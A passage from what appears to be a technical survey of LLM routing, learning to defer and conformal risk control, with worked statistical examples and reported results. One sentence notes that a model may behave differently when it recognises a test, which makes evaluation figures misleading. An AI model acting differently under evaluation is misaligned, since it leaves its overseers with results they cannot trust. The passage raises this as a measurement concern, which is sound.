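A designer can sort inputs into categories and measure each model's error rate in each, instead of scoring inputs one at a time. *The Workload–Router–Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that first labels a request safe or unsafe, then sorts unsafe requests into nine kinds of hazard, each with its own policy. It also proposes a table of failures for every combination of model, subject and type of failure, built from thousands of sessions. Such categories are easy to explain and audit. This method fails when the classifier puts a request in the wrong category, or when one category mixes easy and hard requests. "Medicine", for example, includes both the definition of a fever and the dose of a drug for a newborn.

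The alternative is to derive the groups from the data. A clustering algorithm can group similar requests, or a decision tree can search for combinations of features where errors are common. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, allows categories to depend on the training data, as long as the guarantee comes from separate calibration examples. Using the same examples to choose the groups and to test them makes a model look more reliable than it is, because some regions pass by chance. For example, if an algorithm tests 100 regions where the model falls just short of the standard, and the check passes such a region 5% of the time, five will pass on average.

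### Estimates without labels

All of these methods need someone to mark answers right or wrong. Patterns of agreement can sometimes replace the marking. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent. Two models with accuracies a_i and a_j agree when both are right or both are wrong, and it follows that

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)

If the first and second models agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first model, (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so its accuracy is 90%, provided the models do better than chance. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two.

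Rozza and colleagues use a more general version for questions with several possible answers. Their algorithm guesses the right answers from its current estimate of each model's reliability, re-estimates reliability from those guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. They tested it with nine small models on 1,560 questions. Weighting the models' answers by these estimates was 76.9% accurate, compared with 76.2% when the reliabilities came from labelled examples, 75.0% for the best single model and 63.0% for a simple majority vote. The difference between the first two figures was too small to show that either method is better.

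The estimates depend on the models making mistakes independently. Suppose the first two models are each right 80% of the time but always give the same answer, while the third is independent and right 70% of the time. The agreement rates are 100%, 62% and 62%, and the formula gives the first two models an accuracy of 100%. Rozza and colleagues found more agreement on wrong answers than independence would predict, and their method's average confidence was 99.1%, while its accuracy was 76.9%. The method also gives each model a single reliability for all questions, so a designer drawing competence regions would have to run it separately within each category, and would still need labels to show that a region meets a standard.

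### How an average hides a bad region

Vovk gives the example of a method that is wrong for 10% of men and for no women. If there are equal numbers of each, its overall error rate is 5%, which is not the rate for either group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention often helps least where a model is weakest, even though one might expect the model to be less confident there.

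"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" tested image and text classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading shortcut works for most examples. In one set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube to treat it. A model can learn to look for the tube and then miss the fluid in patients without one, who may be untreated. On all five datasets, average accuracy improved as models abstained on more inputs. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the inputs raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. On CelebA, a hair-colour task on photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

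Abstaining on low-confidence inputs can lower accuracy within a group, because a model that relies on a shortcut is confidently wrong where the shortcut fails. Suppose a model gets 60 of a group's 100 inputs right, then abstains on the 30 with the lowest confidence, 25 of which it had right. That leaves 35 right answers out of 70, so accuracy drops from 60% to 50%. No threshold can fix a confidence score that ranks wrong answers above right ones within a group. When Jones and colleagues trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy in every group. That training requires group labels, which a designer may not have.

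Later work supports the warning but shows that the size of the effect varies. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with little training data, so abstention can widen existing gaps. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system that predicts students' answers abstained at nearly the same rate for every gender, between 19% and 22%. But the rate was 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones, a difference that a check by gender alone would have missed. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that researchers usually test abstention methods only on broad groups and don't examine differences between smaller subgroups.

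### The price of finer regions

The obvious response is to draw smaller regions and test each one, but this takes a lot of data. If a model's true error rate in a region is ε, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent examples is (1 − ε)^n. To certify that the rate is below ε with a chance of at most δ of being mistaken, a designer who observes no errors needs

n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − ε)

Certifying an error rate under 1% with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) requires 299 held-out examples with no errors. This is the zero-error case of a bound that Vovk discusses. With several regions, the designer can divide the 5% evenly among them to keep the chance of even one false certificate below 5%.

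| Regions | Confidence for each | Examples for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 99% | 459 | 2,295 |
| 20 | 99.75% | 597 | 11,940 |
| 100 | 99.95% | 757 | 75,700 |

When the number of regions goes from one to twenty, the stricter confidence level only doubles the number of examples each region needs. Most of the increase in the total comes from needing separate examples for every region. Examples are hardest to collect for rare regions. If a type of request makes up 0.5% of traffic, a designer who waits for 597 of them will have to go through about 119,400 requests.

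These are minimum figures, and a good model can easily fail the test. A single error raises the requirement for one region from 299 examples to 473. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 examples without an error only 22% of the time, and through 597 only 5% of the time. A looser limit requires far fewer examples. For a limit of 10% errors, 29 error-free examples are enough. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), which sets a 10% error limit for each group, requires at least 30 examples per group.

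The arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves the same way on test examples as on real requests. If it saw the test questions in training, it may recall answers that it could not have worked out. It may also behave differently when it recognises a test, for example by refusing dangerous requests more carefully. In either case, a larger test gives a more precise figure that is still misleading. Khaitan and colleagues chose open conjectures partly so that the model would have no published solution to recall, but six of the 100 already had one. Recent, private requests from the designer's own application are safer test examples, at least until the inputs change.

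### Why no guarantee covers every individual input

Without assumptions about the data, regions cannot be made so fine that each input gets its own useful guarantee. Vovk proved this for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the right one is in the set with, say, 95% probability. That guarantee is an average over inputs. For it to hold for each input separately, the set would have to contain, on average, at least 95% of all possible answers. On a question with four options, that means an average of at least 3.8 options, so the set would rule out almost nothing.

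Barber's result applies directly to p(x). A model could have a 90% chance of being right on every request, or it could be certain to be right on 90% of requests and certain to be wrong on the other 10%, scattered with no pattern. If no request ever occurs twice, the records look the same in both cases, however many there are, so a method that makes no assumptions has to allow for both. In the first case, Barber's formula implies that any 95% confidence interval for p(x) from such a method must have an average length of at least 0.75, even with unlimited data, which is too wide to usefully separate 90% from 50%.

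If the same request arrives many times word for word, the designer can test the model on that request alone. Otherwise, the designer can assume that similar requests have similar chances of success, as nearest-neighbour methods do, but the guarantee then depends on how well that assumption holds.

One compromise is to guarantee 95% accuracy for every possible subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% accuracy overall, because even if every error falls in the same tenth, the error rate there is 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves that no method can do substantially better, because the possible subgroups include one made up of exactly the inputs on which the method fails.

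Guarantees are possible again if the designer limits the subgroups in advance. Vovk's version compares a new input only with calibration examples in the same category, so the stated error rate holds within each one. Barber and colleagues extended this to overlapping groups, such as all patients similar to a given patient, as long as the family of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. Others still aim to cover individual inputs, but add assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites a method that does this approximately if the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

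A subgroup guarantee covers only the average within the subgroup, so a certificate for "patients under 25" could hide failures among infants. It also doesn't measure how often the system answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* warns that, under the same error limit, a group with a structurally high error rate will always receive fewer answers than a group with a low one. The group with fewer answers may lose little if its rejected requests go to a better model or a prompt human reviewer. But if they go to a long queue or get no answer, equal error limits produce unequal service, so a designer has to track how often the system answers each group as well as how often it errs.

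## Learning to defer

The estimation methods described so far work out where each model is reliable without changing it. Learning to defer instead trains a model to do well on the inputs that the rest of the pool handles badly. Researchers call the person or model that receives a deferred input the *expert*.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer. As in the ideal rule described earlier, the system compares the model with the expert, so a model that is unsure about a melanoma without pigment should still answer if the doctor is even worse at such cases. Madras and colleagues added the idea of training the model on the mistakes of the whole system, including the doctor's.

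### When the less accurate model is the better partner

In this example, the expert is model A from the running example, which is right on 98% of the 600 routine requests and 53% of the 400 hard ones. A designer wants to train a small second model to work with it. Suppose training can produce either model B, which is right on 90% of both kinds, or a new model C, which is right on only 60% of routine requests but 95% of hard ones.

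| Correct answers | Routine (600) | Hard (400) | Alone (1,000) | Hard requests only, with A on the routine ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 540 | 360 | 900 | 948 |
| Model C | 360 | 380 | 740 | 968 |

B gets 160 more answers right than C on its own, so training for the model's own accuracy favors B. But A makes up for C's weakness, and together they get 20 more answers right than A and B do, so training for the system's accuracy favors C.

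Specialising also makes the system more dependent on its router. If the router sends a share e of each kind of request to the wrong model, the pair with B loses 196e correct answers and the pair with C loses 396e. Once more than 10% of requests are misrouted, the pair with B gets more right. If A is unavailable, C alone answers only 740 correctly.

### The deferral loss and its surrogate

To train for the system's accuracy, a designer needs a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Let h(x) be the model's answer to input x, m the expert's answer and y the right one. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. The deferral loss is

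L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all inputs. It is simply the system's error rate. A designer can add a fee to the second term for the expert's time.

The usual training methods cannot minimise this loss. They change a model's parameters a little at a time, in whichever direction lowers the loss. But a tiny change rarely flips an answer or a decision to defer, so the deferral loss is flat almost everywhere, with jumps where a flip occurs, and gives no direction to follow.

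Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore minimised a *surrogate loss*, a smooth stand-in. Their network treats "defer" as one more class. With K possible labels, it produces K + 1 scores, and a softmax function turns these into positive shares q that add up to 1. The system defers if "defer" has the largest share, and otherwise gives the label with the largest share. The surrogate for one training example is

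−log q_y − 1{m = y} · log q_defer

The first term is the standard classifier loss, and it falls as the right label's share rises. The second term applies only when the expert was right, and it falls as the share for "defer" rises. When the expert was wrong, the example trains the network only to give the right label.

Suppose the right label for some input is 70% likely to be "yes", and the expert is right on such inputs 80% of the time. The average surrogate loss is smallest when the shares for "yes", "no" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.8, or 39%, 17% and 44%. The system correctly defers because the expert is more reliable than the best guess. If the expert were right half the time, the shares would be 47%, 20% and 33%, and the system would answer "yes".

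### What consistency promises

Mozannar and Sontag proved that this works for any probabilities. Their surrogate is therefore *consistent*, meaning that minimising it leads to the best deferral rule. But the proof assumes that the network can represent any function and that the designer minimises the surrogate's average over all possible inputs, which would take unlimited data, so consistency does not bound the error of a deployed router.

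An experiment in the same paper shows that consistency may not help when the model is limited. It used 200 simulated problems, each with two groups of inputs. The expert was good at one group, and the model could only draw a straight boundary between labels. The consistent surrogate did no better than training the model and the deferral rule separately. A variant that ignored the right label whenever the expert was right beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. That variant is not consistent, because with unlimited data and a flexible network it would defer on every input where the expert is right more than half the time, even if the model were almost certain to be right.

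With neural networks, the consistent surrogate did help, mostly when data were scarce. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it beat separate training by about one percentage point on average. With 2,000 training images, it scored 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for separate training. On tweets that might contain hate speech, the difference was about half a point with one simulated expert.

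The tweet experiment also showed that a combined system can be less fair than any of its parts. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often each decision-maker wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English with how often it wrongly flagged other tweets. The gap between the two rates was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 for a system that combined them after separate training. Joint training did not significantly reduce the gap. Madras and colleagues had suggested adding a penalty for such gaps to the loss.

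Later theorists looked for guarantees that account for a model's limits, two of which Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) discuss in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*. *Realizable consistency* means that if some rule the model can represent makes no errors, minimising the surrogate loss finds such a rule. A *consistency bound* limits the system's extra errors based on how far the surrogate loss is from its minimum. Neither property implies the other. Mao and colleagues constructed a surrogate with both, which equals one minus the total share given to the right label and to every expert that was right.

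These bounds can be very loose. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a different surrogate: the extra error rate is at most 2.83 times the square root of the extra surrogate loss. If training came within 0.01 of the smallest possible loss, the bound would still allow an error rate 28 percentage points above the best achievable. The designer also would not know the smallest possible loss, and the best achievable error rate might itself be too high. To limit a real router's errors, the designer needs fresh labelled examples and the threshold methods in the next section.

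### Several experts

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended the surrogate to J experts by giving each one its own "defer" class:

−log q_y − Σ_j 1{m_j = y} · log q_j

This surrogate is also consistent, but it gives poor estimates of each expert's accuracy. In theory, an expert's accuracy equals its share divided by one minus the sum of all the experts' shares. If a trained network gives two experts shares of 30% and 40%, their estimated accuracies are 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 100% and 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 133%. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) describes the same defect with a single expert and notes that the decision to defer can still be correct. The defect may therefore not matter to a designer who only wants the best option for each input, but it does matter to one who allows an expert to answer only above a stated accuracy.

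The formula also lets a mistake about one expert distort the estimates for the others. Verma and colleagues simulated four experts, one of whom guessed at random. As the other three improved, the estimate for the guesser got worse almost in step. Their alternative, one-vs-all, makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label and each expert, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. In a test with 4 to 20 identical experts, its average calibration error was about 2%, compared with about 4.5% for the softmax version. With 20 experts, the softmax version was more accurate despite its worse calibration, but on images of skin lesions and galaxies it sometimes did worse than a classifier that never deferred.

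*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traced the bad probability estimates to a loss that treats labels and experts alike, rather than to the softmax function. It proposed an asymmetric softmax loss that gives valid probabilities.

A larger pool also causes underfitting, in which the network fails to learn patterns in its training data. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) shows that underfitting arises naturally with several experts but needs extra assumptions with one. One reason is that the experts' shares leave less for the labels. Suppose the best label for an input has a 95% chance of being right, and each of ten experts has a 90% chance. Dividing these figures by 1 + 10 × 0.9 = 10 gives the ideal shares, 9.5% for the label and 9% for each expert. The label still comes first, as consistency requires, but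 its lead has shrunk from five percentage points to half a point, so a small training error can reverse the order.

Montreuil and colleagues identify another reason. Each correct expert adds a term to the loss, so an example that six of eight experts get right has seven times the usual weight. Such examples tend to be easy, so the network learns less from the inputs where the choice between answering and deferring matters.

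*When More Experts Hurt* proposes crediting only one correct expert per example. Montreuil and colleagues object that this credits the correct expert that already has the highest score and lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so a rare specialist may never be chosen. In a simulation of this problem, the method never chose the specialist on inputs that other experts could also handle. The surrogate proposed by Montreuil and colleagues uses an ordinary softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert, and it chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

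They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with pools of simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped. The table gives the whole system's accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that never defers | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Separate outputs (Montreuil and colleagues) | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Credit for one correct expert (*When More Experts Hurt*) | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
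| Asymmetric softmax (Cao and colleagues) | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 |
| Total share of right options (Mao and colleagues) | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |

The last method had the strongest guarantees for limited models but the worst accuracy. Its classifier was right on about 10% of images, no better than guessing among ten classes. Montreuil and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, which weakens when the network gives the right options little weight. The researchers who ran the comparison also developed the winning method, so the exact gaps may differ in other set-ups. The result is still good evidence that a consistent surrogate can produce a system worse than a plain classifier.

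The winning method is stable because it abandons much of the original idea. The experts' answers do not enter the part of the loss that trains the labels, so training does not push the model to specialise, and in the running example it would favour B over C. The gains over a plain classifier were also small. In identifying forest types with five trained models as experts, the system scored 93.4%, against 92.9% for the classifier alone, although an oracle router would have beaten the best single model by 9.8 points.

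### Training only the router

Training the model and the deferral rule together is called *one-stage* training. In *two-stage* training, the models are already fixed, and the designer trains only the router. Companies that buy access to commercial language models are usually in this position, because they cannot retrain the models for their own pool. With c_j(x, y) as the cost of sending input x to model j, the loss becomes

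L(r) = E[ Σ_j c_j(x, y) · 1{r(x) = j} ]

The cost can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, plus the model's price. This loss is as flat as the one-stage version, so it needs a surrogate too. A general loss from Mozannar and Sontag covers this case by weighting each model's −log q_j by the difference between the highest cost among the options and that model's cost. Suppose a cheap model answers a request wrongly at a cost of 1.02, a strong one answers it rightly at 0.20, and a third answers wrongly at 1.20. The weights are 0.18, 1.00 and 0, so the example mainly trains the router to pick the strong model. Mao and colleagues also derived two-stage surrogates with the stronger kinds of consistency, but needed additional assumptions for more than two experts.

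Two-stage training cannot make a model specialise, but a designer can still choose models by how well they perform together. If B and C were both available, C would be the better model to pair with A, as long as the router sent fewer than 10% of requests to the wrong model.

### Missing answers and changing experts

Standard one-stage and two-stage training both need every expert's answer to every training example. For 10,000 examples and eight experts, that is 80,000 answers, which is affordable if the experts are language models but seldom if they are doctors. To fill in missing answers, Mozannar and Sontag trained a network on human labels for 5,000 images to predict where a typical annotator would be wrong, then used its predictions for another 50,000 images. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the simulated annotator and 95.1% for a system with separate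 training.

Standard training also assumes that the available experts and their quality won't change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its system handles requests one at a time and scores only the labels and the experts available at that moment. After each choice, it learns only whether that choice was right. To keep learning about the alternatives, it sometimes picks at random, and it gives more weight to what it learns from unlikely picks.

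Dang and colleagues proved that over T requests, the expected extra loss compared with the best fixed rule grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average extra loss per request therefore shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many requests. The proof covers linear scoring rules and assumes one fixed rule can do as well on the surrogate loss as the best rule for each request.

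They tested the system on 100,000 news articles with three simulated experts, who joined and left during the run and whose specialities shifted between topics. Accuracy rose over the run, and the experts the system chose were usually right. In another test, on noisy, blurred-looking photographs with unchanging experts, the system scored 65.2%, compared with 61.5% for a rule that deferred to a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 0.5. The system deferred on about 95% of the images, so most of its advantage came from choosing the right expert.

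The random picks are a serious obstacle to using this method where errors are dangerous. In the news test, half of the first 400 decisions were random, and the rate was still one in ten at the 10,000th article. A random pick could be a label as well as an expert, so the system sometimes deliberately gave an arbitrary answer. A hospital could use such a method only if someone checked those answers or if the system picked randomly only among experts already known to be competent.

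### Choosing what information the expert receives

An expert's accuracy can also depend on what information comes with the request. A fraud checker might do better with details of the customer's device, and a language model with a relevant document, but each may cost money to obtain. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) trained a router to choose an expert and an information source together, before seeing what the source contains.

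Multiplying a standard loss for choosing the expert by one for choosing the source of extra information can lead the system to pick the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert's expected cost is 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, because the information is expensive, while the second expert's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert with no extra information. With exponential losses, however, training compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.6 for the first expert with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.4 for the second and picks the second, because the expensive option counts against the first expert even though the system would never use it.

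The new method avoids this by estimating the error rate of each pair of expert and source separately. It uses one expert without extra information as a reference, since that expert's errors are known for every training example. For each pair, it then estimates the chance of an error when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If those chances are 10% and 60%, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the pair's error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The method can therefore train on examples for which the designer bought only some of the sources.

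On a fact-checking task with three language models and four ways of retrieving documents, the method's average cost was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a surrogate that treats every pair as one more class. On fraud detection, it was 0.253, compared with 0.258. With a budget of 8,000 purchased pieces of information for training on the fraud data, buying some of the sources for more examples gave a cost of 0.256, compared with 0.263 for buying every source for fewer examples. These gaps are small, and they could be even smaller on new requests because the costs come from the same development data that helped to choose the method's settings.

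## Setting a threshold that carries a guarantee

Once each input has a score, the designer must choose a threshold, the lowest score at which the system accepts the model's answer. Designers usually try several thresholds on held-out examples and keep the lowest one whose observed error rate meets the target. Jürgens and colleagues warn that this ignores chance variation, so the error rate on new inputs may exceed the target. An observed rate of 2% could easily come from a true rate of 3%, and a search for the lowest passing threshold tends to pick one whose observed rate is below its true rate by chance.

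Statistical methods replace the observed error rate with a cautious upper limit. They work with any score, because a poor score lowers coverage but the error limit still holds. They assume that calibration examples and future inputs are exchangeable, or make the slightly stronger assumption that both are independent draws from the same population.

### From a count of errors to a limit

Let α be the highest acceptable error rate and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose the designer fixes one threshold before looking at any labels. Each calibration example is then rejected, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses this division to prove that the number of errors among n accepted examples follows a binomial distribution, with an error probability equal to the selective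 risk.

The Clopper–Pearson bound turns the number of errors into an upper limit. If k of the n accepted answers are wrong, the limit is the rate b at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} (n choose j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

With 10 errors in 100 accepted answers and δ = 0.1, b is 15.0%. With 20 errors in 200, it is 13.3%, because a larger sample estimates the error rate more precisely. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ, which is the calculation used earlier to certify regions.

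A simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n) to the observed rate. It gives 20.7% for the first case, so a designer using it would reject many acceptable thresholds. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) recommends the exact binomial bound whenever each answer is either right or wrong.

### Average limits and high-probability limits

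If b is at most α, the designer can claim that the selective risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability refers to the draw of the calibration set. Once the designer has drawn it and set the threshold, the true risk is fixed and either meets the limit or does not. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought this kind of guarantee to neural networks that abstain. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extended it to many other measures of error by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test.

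*Conformal risk control* offers a different guarantee, which limits the average loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting at which

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × average calibration loss + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. For a model that abstains, the loss can be 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The condition is then (accepted errors + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α. With 999 calibration examples and a 2% limit, the threshold may let through 19 errors. The extra 1 allows for the new input being an error too. The proof uses exchangeability, under which the new input is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000.

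The limit holds on average over all possible calibration sets, so a threshold chosen from one particular set can easily exceed it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They set a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although some of that variation came from the limited number of test images.

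Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose the limit is 2% and δ = 0.1. A method whose thresholds have a true risk of 1% in half of calibrations and 3% in the other half meets the average limit but not the high-probability one. If the true risk is instead 2% in 95% of calibrations and 30% in the rest, the method meets the high-probability limit, but its average risk is 3.4%. The high-probability limit better suits a hospital that calibrates a system once and uses it for a year, because the hospital relies on a single threshold. The average limit is more useful to a company that recalibrates often and cares about its total number of errors.

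### Errors among all inputs or among answers

Conformal risk control with this loss limits the accepted-error risk, which is the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer. The people who receive the answers may care more about the selective risk, which is the share of answers that are wrong. If the system answers only 10% of inputs, a 2% limit on the accepted-error risk allows one answer in five to be wrong.

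The method does not apply directly to selective risk, because it requires that the loss on each example never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk can rise, as it did in the groups where abstaining lowered accuracy. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the designer sets.

One way around the problem is to score each accepted wrong answer 1 − α and each accepted right answer −α. The selective risk is at most α exactly when the average score is zero or less. But the average score also goes up and down as the threshold changes. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier rule based on this score, which takes the loosest threshold where the number of accepted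 errors plus one is at most α times the number of accepted answers. They constructed a case with 25 calibration examples and a 20% target in which the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over calibrations, is 20.8%, so the rule does not guarantee its target.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two ways to force the loss to be monotone, but neither helps much here. The first replaces each example's loss with the highest value it takes at any stricter threshold, which preserves the guarantee for a finite sample. However, a stricter threshold could reject any right answer, so this method removes all credit for right answers and the system accepts nothing. The second smooths only the average curve, and its guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without limit.

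*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. Monotone losses make the chosen threshold stable when one example changes, and that stability limits the risk. A designer can then try to show stability in some other way. Wang and colleagues do this by starting from a threshold certified as safe on separate data and loosening it by a limited number of examples. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, their better version answered 77.5% of questions with a 7.8% error rate, against a 20% limit. The model could have answered almost everything with a 16.0% error rate, so the guarantee led the method to withhold more than a fifth of the answers unnecessarily. A less cautious choice of starting threshold raised coverage to 99.97%. They also ran Learn Then Test, which answered more questions than their better version in 51 of 60 comparisons.

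### A router with a stated limit

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, applied the Clopper–Pearson bound to a router that picks a model before either one runs. It chooses between a cheap model, Mixtral 8x7B, and GPT-4, which cost 24.5 times as much. Both models date from 2023, so the results illustrate the method and say little about current models. The router works as follows:

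1. Label each past question "unsafe" if Mixtral got it wrong and GPT-4 got it right, and "safe" otherwise.
2. Convert the questions into embeddings and train a simple classifier, the *gate*, to estimate the probability that a question is safe.
3. For each possible threshold t on separate calibration questions, count the n(t) questions that score at least t and the k(t) unsafe ones among them.
4. Compute the Clopper–Pearson bound from k(t) and n(t), and choose the lowest threshold at which it is no more than α.
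5. Send new questions that reach the threshold to Mixtral and the rest to GPT-4.

Before training a gate, a designer can check whether the limit is within reach. Let π be the share of all questions that are safe. Let T be the share of safe questions that the gate sends to the cheap model, and F the same share for unsafe ones. The violation rate, meaning the share of unsafe questions among those sent to the cheap model, is (1 − π)F ÷ ((1 − π)F + πT). Setting this to be no more than α and rearranging gives

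T ÷ F ≥ C, where C = (1 − π)(1 − α) ÷ (πα)

On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, 64.6% of questions were safe. With α = 0.30, C is (0.354 × 0.70) ÷ (0.646 × 0.30) = 1.28, so the gate has to accept safe questions at least 1.28 times as often as unsafe ones. A gate that accepted 64% of the safe questions and 50% of the unsafe ones would just meet the limit. When C is 1 or less, the cheap model could take every question. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, C was 1.10 for Mixtral at α = 0.20 but 10.92 for Code Llama 34B, a model built for programming. Uddin and Bauer think a gate as simple as theirs typically can't meet a C above 2.

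C shows whether some threshold could meet the limit, but not what share of questions the cheap model could answer. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) proves an upper bound on that share. If a model's error rate over all inputs is μ, a system that keeps selective risk at α must withhold at least (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of its answers. With violations in place of errors, a perfect gate on GSM8K would have to withhold only (0.354 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70 = 7.7% of questions from Mixtral. The actual gate withheld 63.3%, largely because it could barely tell safe questions from unsafe ones, with an AUROC of 0.578 compared with 0.678 on MMLU.

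Uddin and Bauer set δ at 0.10 and compared the router with ordinary tuning, which takes the lowest threshold whose observed violation rate meets the limit.

| Test and limit | Rule | Sent to Mixtral | Violations | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 30% | Clopper–Pearson | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| GSM8K, 30% | Ordinary tuning | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| GSM8K, 30% | Score of at least 0.5 | 100% | 35.4% | 97% |
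| MMLU, 20% | Clopper–Pearson | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU, 20% | Ordinary tuning | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |
| MMLU, 20% | Score of at least 0.5 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 96% |

Ordinary tuning missed the limit on GSM8K by 1.7 percentage points, but this is weak evidence that its true violation rate was too high. The results come from a single split of the data, and the tuned router sent only about 670 test questions to Mixtral, so chance alone moves the measured rate by about 1.8 points. The argument for the Clopper–Pearson version therefore depends mainly on its proof.

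The guarantee also counts a question as "safe" when both models get it wrong, because sending it to GPT-4 would not have helped. The 28.0% therefore leaves out some of Mixtral's wrong answers, and in a subject where both models always fail, the violation rate would be zero. The router limits the harm from replacing GPT-4 but does not establish a competence region for Mixtral. To establish one, a designer could use the same procedure with the label "Mixtral is right".

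### How the search breaks the guarantee

The Clopper–Pearson bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but the router's algorithm tries many. It starts with the loosest threshold, which accepts every calibration question, and raises it until it passes. Uddin, Khider and Bauer introduced this method in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026). They argued that it needs no correction for multiple tests because it is a form of fixed-sequence testing.

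Learn Then Test, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, describes fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in an order set in advance and stops at the first failure. When the risk is that a threshold is too loose, the natural order starts with the strictest. To approve any bad threshold, the procedure must first approve the earliest bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. Uddin and colleagues' algorithm instead continues after a failure and stops at the first pass, so each bad threshold it tests adds to the chance of approving one by luck.

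A small example shows the difference. Take α = 0.5, δ = 0.25 and five calibration questions whose scores are unrelated to safety, so the true violation rate is the same at every threshold. The thresholds accept the top one, two, three, four or five questions. Under the Clopper–Pearson bound, a single question can never pass, sets of two, three or four pass only with no violations, and the set of five passes only with at most one. So whenever the top three or four pass, the top two pass as well.

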